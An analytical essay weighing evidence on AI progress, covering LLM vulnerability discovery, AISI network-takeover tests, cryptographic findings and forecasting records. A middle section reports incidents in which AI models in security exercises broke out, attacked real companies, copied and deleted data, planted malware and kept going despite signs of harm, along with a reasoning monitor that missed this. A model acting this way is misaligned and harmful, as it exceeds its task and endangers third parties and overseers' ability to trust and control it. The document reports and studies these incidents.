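Ptacek's main evidence is a method that Carlini described to him. A short script runs Claude once for each source file in a project, asking it to start from that file and look for an exploitable flaw. The script then gives each report to a fresh run of the model, which tries to confirm it. Ptacek puts the method's success rate at almost 100 per cent. Carlini's team at Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 confirmed, serious flaws.

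Presumably he means that nearly all the reports that pass the second stage are genuine. That would be impressive because even an accurate filter passes many false reports when genuine ones are rare, which is also why intrusion detectors were disappointing. If only 50 of 1,000 first-stage reports are genuine, a second stage that judges 95 per cent of reports correctly will pass as many false ones as genuine ones. A model that judged reports only by reading the code would struggle to do much better, but one that tries the attack can check whether it works. The success rate doesn't measure how many flaws the model missed.

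Ptacek connects these results with "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that data and computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. Carlini's results show that a model can find many flaws without specialised tools, but the tools may still help, because Ptacek reports no comparison of the same model with and without them. One of his friends, who works for a large vendor, still expects people who can combine agents with program analysis to have the advantage in future. The friend also thinks layered defences will keep attacks difficult even when flaws are easy to find.

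The best researcher Ptacek knows agrees that agents will produce working attacks on practically everything, but considers them variations on well-documented themes. Many techniques exist only in experts' heads, and models may not rediscover them. Ptacek accepts that this leaves room for people at the very top of the field. But in his 15 years of finding flaws for a living, his most important discoveries tended to be the boring ones.

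If he is right, attackers will no longer need to choose their targets carefully. Skilled people used to ignore routers, printers and other dull devices because a good attack on a browser was worth far more, but an agent can attack all of them cheaply. Many of these devices are in hospitals and small banks, where somebody may have to update them in person.

Ptacek's essay is strong evidence that models are useful, but he doesn't share the fears of AI-risk researchers. He imagines a politician who lists job losses, energy prices, computer security and "basilisks" (a vengeful superintelligence from an internet thought experiment) as dangers of AI. He says two of these risks are real, but computer security isn't one of them. He worries that frightened lawmakers will restrict security research.

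### Mythos and its critics

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it gave the model only to selected partners. The company said that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In his reply, *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that the ability wasn't new, that the improvement was modest and that much cheaper models could find the same flaws.

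As evidence that the ability was old, Newport cites a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of a set of known flaws. But the researchers, at the University of Illinois, had given GPT-4 a public description of each flaw. Without the descriptions, it exploited only 7 per cent. Finding a flaw was therefore much harder for GPT-4 than exploiting one that somebody had described. Newport acknowledges this difference, and he is right that Opus 4.6 was finding unknown flaws before Mythos appeared.

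Newport also notes that Mythos scored 83.1 per cent on a well-known security benchmark, compared with 66.6 per cent for Opus 4.6, and calls this solid incremental progress. The same scores mean that the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4 to 16.9 per cent. We can't tell from either description how well the benchmark represents real software, and Newport fairly warns that developers can tune a model to a test.

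Newport's best-known evidence comes from the security company AISLE. Anthropic had advertised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system as one of Mythos's discoveries. AISLE researcher Stanislav Fort gave the code containing that flaw to eight small, cheap models, and all eight detected it. Newport also cites the head of Hugging Face, who reported that small models had recovered much of Mythos's analysis. A reader replied that this was the same experiment, so Newport had counted it twice.

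The reader also quoted AISLE's own caveat that it gave the models the flawed function directly, often with a hint about what to look for. Suppose an operating system contains 100,000 functions, one of which has the flaw. A small model might recognise it every time but also wrongly flag 5 per cent of the sound functions. The one real flaw would then be among about 5,000 false alarms.

AISLE's result is good evidence that recognising this flaw doesn't require an exceptional model, but finding it in a whole operating system is a different task. AISLE answers that a well-designed system can narrow down the code before passing it to the model. That may be true, but this experiment didn't test it.

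The people who maintain the software provide better evidence about Mythos. In April 2026 Mozilla reported that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos had found. Mozilla added that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen. Newport had quoted the researcher Philo Groves, who noted that Mythos's attack on Firefox worked only with some common security features disabled. This is a reason to doubt that Mythos could easily take over a real user's browser, but the flaws it found were real.

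By autumn the effect had spread well beyond one browser. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that developers patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. The developers count almost any bug that might affect security, so the total includes many minor ones, and it doesn't separate flaws found by AI from those found by people. But Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

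Newport concludes that we should discount almost everything AI companies claim until someone independent has checked it, and most hackers would agree. By that rule, Mozilla's repairs and AISI's tests should count for more than Anthropic's announcement or Newport's suspicion of it.

### "Machine speed"

Marcus Hutchins has fought automated attacks for most of his career. In 2017 he stopped WannaCry, a worm that spread from computer to computer by itself and encrypted their files. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, September 2026), he criticizes security vendors who say that AI has made attackers so fast that only AI can stop them.

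Hutchins points out that attacks have been automated since the Morris worm of 1988. In 2003 a worm called SQL Slammer doubled the number of computers it had infected every 8.5 seconds. LLMs are slow by comparison, and he reckons that the WannaCry worm could infect hundreds of machines in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". The slow part of a ransomware attack comes later, when human operators move through a company's network looking for more powerful accounts. The security company CrowdStrike found that in 2025 attackers took an average of 29 minutes to get beyond the first machine. That time was already falling before ChatGPT existed, so Hutchins sees little reason to credit AI with the decline.

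Hutchins also doubts that many criminals use AI. Most of them can buy a finished service more cheaply than they can build one with a model, and their attacks already succeed often enough without it. The flyingpenguin blog post *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* accuses him of accepting CrowdStrike's 29-minute figure while rejecting another from the same report, an 89 per cent rise in attacks by people using AI. The accusation is only partly fair. Hutchins mainly objects that the rise doesn't show that AI made attacks faster, and such attacks could still be rare after a rise of that size.

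For evidence of ability, Hutchins cited AISI's test of Mythos Preview. The model took over the simulated network in only three of ten attempts, even though nobody was defending it. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which Hutchins priced at between $2,500 and $12,500. Counting the failed attempts, each success therefore cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000, and he observed that a criminal could hire several people for that much.

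His figures were reasonable for Mythos Preview, but later models soon overtook it. AISI built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), a trade news report, gives the number of runs and their cost.

| Model | Simulated network | Full takeovers | Cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Small, weakly defended | 3 of 10 runs | $8,000–42,000 (Hutchins's estimate) |
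| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | $429 (median) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 runs | $168 (median) |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate on this network is probably at least 78 per cent. At that rate, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5 per cent of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). We can't extend this figure to other networks, because all twelve runs attacked the same one. If criminals take the cheapest route, as Hutchins says, a price of $168 now counts against his conclusion, because it gives them a reason to use a model instead of hiring people.

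AISI's results don't contradict his advice about defence. The simulated network had no security team, cloud systems or real users. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The NCSC, which helped to design the test, warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks. It thought open models would probably have similar abilities during 2027.

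Hutchins was also writing just as criminals began to use AI more. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining hacking software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. They worked faster, searched more exhaustively and spent less than attackers without such tools. But the NCSC found that they exploited no new kind of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks were also noisy, so watchful defenders could easily notice them.

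Hutchins's defensive advice therefore held up better than his claim that few attackers use AI. Even if sceptics are right that these attacks weren't novel, that isn't a reason to doubt that they are dangerous, because an attacker who can quickly try known methods on many systems doesn't need new ones.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics

Hutchins thinks AI's discoveries of unknown flaws are derivative, because a model looks for variations on mistakes that people have documented over 50 years. The best evidence against this view comes from cryptography, where researchers have used models to find new weaknesses in the mathematics itself.

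In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its researchers had used Mythos Preview to discover two cryptographic attacks, neither of which affected a system in use. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's safety margin.

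The cryptographer Matthew Green explained on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that outsiders could confirm the HAWK attack more easily than the AES attack. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours on a weakened version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES attack makes a very long calculation somewhat shorter, but still too long to run, so nobody can check it that way. A computer can check a formal proof of the improvement, but an expert still has to make sure it proves the right statement.

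In a more serious case, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December 2026 that their separate tests of unreleased models had exposed weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These are flaws in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies had told the US government and were withholding their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. But both companies had planned to replace their own cryptography several years from now, and they moved that date up to the first half of 2027.

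*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that had unsettled financial markets before the announcement. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) presents the joint statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse was imminent.

Nobody has published an attack, and a strict follower of "proof of concept, or leave" might object to that. But security researchers have long accepted a private demonstration to the people who must repair the damage, and something similar happened here. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that the US government had briefed the NCSC, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Secrecy is also more justified here than for a browser flaw, because replacing the cryptography in banks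 and government networks takes years.

These findings leave little doubt that the models are useful. They also weaken the argument that models can only recombine documented tricks, since generations of cryptographers had examined these systems and missed the weaknesses. The companies are keeping their methods secret, so outsiders can't yet tell how much the researchers contributed and how much the models did.

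### Models that attacked real companies

Models have also attacked real systems without anyone intending it. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. By September it had found four, all in security exercises built by the same outside company. In each one, Claude was instructed to break into a fictional company's computers and told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

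Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository, where 15 real systems installed it, and then entered a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a company unrelated to the exercise, but stopped when it concluded the company was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

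According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer. Most of the models that reached real systems, whichever company made them, got in by basic means. These incidents are weak evidence of how skilled the models were, but good evidence of what models may do when something goes wrong.

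In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic initially called the three cases it knew about closer to a failure in how it ran the tests than a failure of alignment. It had told the models that everything was simulated and had asked them to attack. Security exercises often contain realistic details, so a convincing target wasn't necessarily real. The models pursued only the task they had been given, and the newest of them stopped on its own.

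Six weeks later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic changed its mind and attributed the attacks to misaligned behaviour. It said the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and had recklessly continued even when their actions might do harm. Anthropic also regretted relying so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

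The change of view is based partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident, sometimes after altering the evidence it saw. When they gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, it more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it had seemed, because the model continued the attack in most of the reruns.

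Some of this evidence is ambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system when they saw each one in isolation, but unlike the original, they hadn't seen the instructions saying that everything was simulated. A model that has practised in thousands of simulations also has good reason to expect another. Suppose only one exercise in 1,000 is connected to real systems by mistake, and the model sees evidence that is 100 times more likely in a real system than in a simulation. The chance that the system is real then rises from 0.1 per cent to only about 9 per cent.

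Given those numbers, a model could reasonably believe that it was probably in a simulation, but a 9 per cent chance of attacking an innocent company is far too high to justify going ahead with an exercise. The case for recklessness is therefore stronger than the case for biased reasoning. However, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, which is separate evidence of bias.

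Two other incidents are harder to blame on configuration. In the first, OpenAI's models had to exploit a previously unknown flaw to get out of their test environment. OpenAI said in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack on Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but that concerns its response, not the models' decision to attack. In the second, AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access because it wanted them to have the tools a real attacker would have (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real people and systems outside their task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies the model as Mythos 5.

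The two explanations are compatible, because each harmful run needed both a way out and a model willing to take it. The probability of harm is

P(harm) = P(the model can reach real systems) × P(it attacks them | it can reach them)

Anthropic built a replica of the Mythos 5 exercise to estimate how often models act harmfully when a test is accidentally open to the internet. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so in about 30 per cent. If one test in 10,000 were open in this way, 141,000 tests (about as many as Anthropic reviewed in July) would produce around 11 harmful runs at the 80 per cent rate and four at the 30 per cent rate. Anthropic built the replica to provoke this behaviour, so the rates in ordinary tests may be much lower.

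Practitioners who call such incidents failures of control are therefore right about one of two necessary causes. Anthropic accepts that fixing the controls would have prevented its four incidents. But controls also depend on somebody noticing when a model misbehaves. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

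These incidents are the strongest evidence from real systems against dismissing harmful AI as science fiction. They include several real examples of AI doing harm without malice, which Schneier argued was possible. They give much less support to fears of extinction. In its four cases, Anthropic found no model that pursued a goal beyond its task, worked with other models or tried to hide what it had done. All the models had been told to attack something, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

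### Why skill at hacking need not be general

Hacking is among the tasks best suited to reinforcement learning because developers can build thousands of vulnerable programs and automatically reward every working exploit. Rapid progress in hacking is therefore a poor guide to progress in work that is hard to score, such as advising on a merger.

Defending a network requires much of the same technical knowledge as attacking one, but Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least at first. He starts from Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. Hutchins similarly argues that an attacking agent can usually tell at once whether a step has worked, while a defending agent has to find out where the intruder is and what they have taken, without shutting down services the company needs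 or treating its own staff as criminals.

Someone can therefore accept every result in AISI's table and still doubt that LLMs lead to general intelligence. But the results count against one version of that doubt. Hutchins suspected in 2025 that developers made models look capable by building sub-models for particular problems. The models that took over Zero Energy are general-purpose products, and nobody had planted a route for them to find. AISI says that they formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which it had never seen models do in its simulated networks. These models adapted to an unfamiliar problem, which is part of what people mean by general intelligence, though they did so on a task where they could check whether each idea had worked.

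## Predictions made in advance, and tests that could decide

After a model takes over a simulated network, almost anyone can explain why that was inevitable or why it doesn't matter. A prediction written down beforehand is harder to adjust to fit the result. Carlini complains that people with confident opinions about AI usually word them too vaguely to be refuted. No result could disprove "AIs can never reason", for example. The claim "an AI will never beat a human at Go" is specific enough that a single match could disprove it.

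In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) asked readers about 30 precise questions. They answered half by giving the probability that something would happen, and the other half by giving a numerical range they were 90 per cent sure would contain the answer. He offered to email them every January from 2026 to 2030 to remind them of their forecasts.

Ranges like these are a good way to catch overconfidence. Someone who answers 15 such questions and really is right 90 per cent of the time should miss one or two. If the questions are independent, the chance of missing five or more is only about 1.3 per cent. The direction of the misses matters too. If the true answers keep landing above a reader's ranges, the reader underestimated AI, but if they land on both sides, the reader only underestimated how hard AI is to predict. (One surprising model can push several answers the same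 way, so five misses in a single year would be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.)

AI researchers once did well at forecasting AI progress. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 of them for forecasts with 90 per cent ranges. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that years later they had been wrong only once, by expecting AI to have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds, though wide ranges are easy to get right. But a review of how experts had fared in 2022 and 2023, which Piper helped to write, concluded that machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people were all surprised by how fast LLMs improved.

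Forecasts for 2025 were better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts were mostly close to the results, but the median for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, was 20 points too low. So people who follow AI closely enough to fill in a forecasting survey also underestimated its progress in security.

### Barriers that sceptics named beforehand

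The best-known security sceptics rarely attached dates to their doubts, so the clearest tests come from sceptics outside the profession. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) predicted that reinforcement learning would not generalise much beyond domains where answers are easy to check, and that reports of models producing innovations by themselves would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. Ruthenis still expects some later kind of AI to kill everyone by default within a year of its invention.

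Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, distinguished shallow thinking, which covers recall and step-by-step logic, from the deep thinking that produces good jokes and scientific ideas. Lunt thought LLMs were terrible at deep thinking, and predicted that by the end of 2027 they would still generate no important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident" and people would broadly acknowledge that LLMs had plateaued.

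In March 2025, Carlini listed several supposed limits of LLMs and noted that models had already partly crossed most of them. For example, people said an LLM could never do better than its training data, but researchers trained LLMs on chess games between weak players and got models that played better than any of those players. The last barrier he could think of was that LLMs might never generate new knowledge.

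The most thorough tests of that barrier have been in mathematics. In January 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, put AI at about the level of a contest problem. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026) calls that view obsolete by May. Meanwhile, a challenge called First Proof had given entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions, chosen because they were unlikely to be in any model's training data. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* quotes an estimate of about eight solved, along with "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Checking the solutions was hard because errors were often buried in tedious calculations. For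 a second batch in June, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) published referees' reports on the AI solutions.

On 1 August OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, Astra, had made ten further advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. The results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had also tried and failed to solve other major problems, and had solved none of the Millennium Prize problems "(yet)". In November an AI-assisted proof settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

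Both sceptics' predictions about new discoveries have therefore failed in mathematics, Lunt's more than a year before its deadline. Ruthenis had allowed for this, writing that if AI solved mathematics, it might invalidate the other predictions. A sceptic can still ask for new concepts instead of new theorems. Carlini had pointed out that "new" usually means applying old ideas to different problems, which describes some of the AI results well. For example, the proof of one Erdős problem, described in Quanta Magazine, drew on a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to it before. But human mathematicians get a lot of credit for doing the same.

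Another supposed limit was that LLMs can't learn from a few examples. François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure this ability. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. When Chollet and colleagues published the test in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent.

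ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small interactive worlds that a player has to explore. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored less than 1 per cent. Eight months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent in the standard one, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79. If the adaptations only let the model keep notes it would otherwise have lost, the standard setup understated its ability. If they gave it information about how such games work, people did part of the learning for it. Even 70 per cent is far more than a sceptic could have expected from the scores in March.

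Lunt also relied on the objection that a fixed number of layers limits what a network can work out without writing anything down. That limit has risen quickly. *Think Fast*, using data up to April 2026, predicted that by 2028 LLMs would be able to solve, without writing out any reasoning, problems that take people more than seven minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra had already reached between 15 and 40 minutes, a level forecast for around the end of the decade.

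### Warnings and timelines that failed

Enthusiasts have been making wrong predictions about AI for much longer than sceptics have. Carlini recalls that in the 1970s the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. More recently, the warnings about GPT-2 came long before LLMs could do serious harm.

The most detailed recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Later that year, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised this to between 70 and 90 per cent. The scenario had AI matching the best human programmers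 in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace, that would take 26 to 33 months, moving the date to between about May 2027 and the start of 2028.

These grades can't show whether the most alarming part of the scenario is right, because it comes after that date. Lunt read the calculations behind it and found that the crucial inputs were the forecasters' own guesses about how many years each step would take. The forecasters have also changed their minds repeatedly. FutureSearch, whose staff told them in 2025 that progress would be slower, says they moved towards its view that year, and that two of them returned to shorter timelines early in 2026. FutureSearch now finds many of the scenario's details uncomfortably close to reality.

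Other forecasts have mixed records. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's main predictions and finds three on track, four undecided and one clearly wrong. The wrong one was that openly released models would fade. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought it plausible that models would finish eight-hour programming tasks by that August, but they hadn't. One of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, quoted by Second Thoughts, admitted that AI propaganda had been less effective than feared.

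Anthropic's official forecast can soon be checked. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, the company expected systems at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6 per cent. AI has come close to that level in mathematics, but the forecast is much broader because it covers most disciplines.

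AI-risk researchers have also underestimated progress. In her earlier work on timelines, Ajeya Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year. A retrospective by Scott Alexander, quoted by a commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, puts the true figure at 200 per cent. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at 30 per cent a year (1.3⁵) and 243-fold at 200 per cent (3⁵).

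Cotra's later forecasts are among the most useful on either side because each has a probability. In January 2026 she gave AI about an 80 per cent chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20 per cent chance of doing each of five harder ones. She scored the forecasts in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Result by mid-August | Task with a 20% chance | Result by mid-August |
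|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Making games | Make a passable visual novel | Probably done | Make a very good text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
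| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

If Cotra's probabilities were right, she should expect AI to do five of the ten tasks by December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). It had done about four by mid-August, so she was slightly cautious at worst. Which tasks it did is more informative than the total. AI did both mathematical tasks but neither of the logistical ones, even though there is money to be made from selling automatic wedding planning. Cotra adds that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most real work.

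### How long a task can a model finish?

Many of these forecasts depend on a measurement by METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which it should succeed half the time. In simplified form, if the horizon is *h*, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

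P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of only 10 hours. A long horizon doesn't mean that a model works unaided for that long, or that anyone could rely on it to finish.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time for AI time horizons of seven months since 2019, perhaps falling to four in 2024. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March she had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. The 95 per cent interval for that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, since METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

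METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks and published a new report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from five hours to 40 takes three doublings, or about 11 months. Forty hours was the top of the range Cotra had considered likely for the end of the year.

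The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number does not change the ratios between them. Errors would affect the trend if METR had given the hardest tasks to its fastest people, since that would distort the times for long tasks more than for short ones.

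Multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Difficulty therefore rose much less from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases in length.

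The bigger dispute is whether the measurement applies to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. By his numbers, OpenAI's models could do real tasks of only about 12 minutes at that reliability.

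Part of this gap could come from requests that nobody could satisfy. If 15 per cent of real requests were impossible or too unclear to satisfy, a model would have to succeed on 94 per cent of the others to succeed on 80 per cent overall (0.80 / 0.85). With β equal to 1, its 80 per cent horizon would fall from a quarter of *h* to a sixteenth, although its ability hadn't changed. If 20 per cent were impossible, no task would be short enough for the model to reach 80 per cent overall. But a fourfold reduction leaves most of a 33-fold gap unexplained, and Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

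### The remaining case for doubt

Leading models still guess when they don't know something. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. In autumn 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers to 59 per cent of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and Claude Opus 5.5 to 50 per cent. At a rate of 59 per cent, a model that fails to answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly gives about 24 wrong answers.

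The way developers score answers can encourage this. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can only help. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, a model with probability *p* of being right should answer only when

p > k / (1 + k)

so a penalty of three points makes guessing worthwhile only above 75 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on just 4 per cent of the questions it couldn't answer. Frequent guessing is therefore a serious fault in some of the best models, but LLMs in general don't have to do it.

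LLMs also learn from far more text than people do. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, whereas a 13-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words. In Cotra's Pokémon example, however, Claude Fable finished one of the games in about 50 hours, which she thinks is close to what a ten-year-old would need. She estimates that a child's brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a leading model about 4 × 10¹¹ per token. At those rates, the model would have to process 2,500 tokens a second to use as much computation as the child. This comparison excludes what each had learned beforehand, including any Pokémon guides the model read and the child's first ten years. The sceptics' point about data holds for learning from scratch, but is much less certain for learning something new that builds on earlier training.

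The best evidence for doubt is about judgement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between how AI does on tasks with verifiable answers and how it does on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and don't conclude that it is weak. METR's results the same month fit their description. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

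Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested six models on its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of them, including the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Ruthenis's main prediction, that reinforcement learning wouldn't carry over to work that is hard to check, has so far held up much better than the prediction about discoveries.

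### Which part of the system deserves the credit?

None of these scores directly shows whether language modelling leads to general intelligence, because the systems that earned them combine pretraining on text with reinforcement learning, tools and sometimes a program that controls when the model takes notes or checks its work. A sceptic can credit the proofs of the theorems to reinforcement learning, and an enthusiast can reply that reinforcement learning couldn't have worked if the network hadn't first learned from text.

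Sometimes both are right. Suppose a network with only pretraining solves 2 per cent of a set of problems, a network with only reinforcement learning solves none, and a network with both solves 60 per cent. Pretraining then adds 2 points to an untrained network and 60 to one that already has reinforcement learning. We could average the two and get 31, but that is only a convention for sharing credit, and a developer couldn't use it to predict what would happen with twice as much pretraining or reinforcement learning.

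Whether a model's abilities come from pretraining or reinforcement learning matters more for forecasting than for judging danger, since a system that can break into a hospital's network is equally dangerous either way. If pretraining supplies a general ability that reinforcement learning brings out, developers can expect progress in many fields at once. If reinforcement learning builds each ability separately, progress should stay concentrated in fields where they can write automatic checks.

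A high score can't distinguish these possibilities unless they predicted different scores. Suppose an enthusiast had given a 90 per cent chance that an LLM would pass ARC-AGI-2 by the end of 2026. If a sceptic had given 60 per cent, expecting developers to practise on similar puzzles, a pass should multiply the odds in the enthusiast's favour by only 1.5 (0.9 / 0.6). If the sceptic had said 5 per cent, it should multiply them by 18. This is why Carlini asks doubters to commit to a particular threshold before anyone reaches it.

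Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that benchmarks can usually rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another. A rise from 70 to 80 per cent might be a trivial improvement or the difference between a useless assistant and a reliable one. For scientific breakthroughs, even a 1 per cent success rate could change the world.

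### Experiments that would separate the two sides

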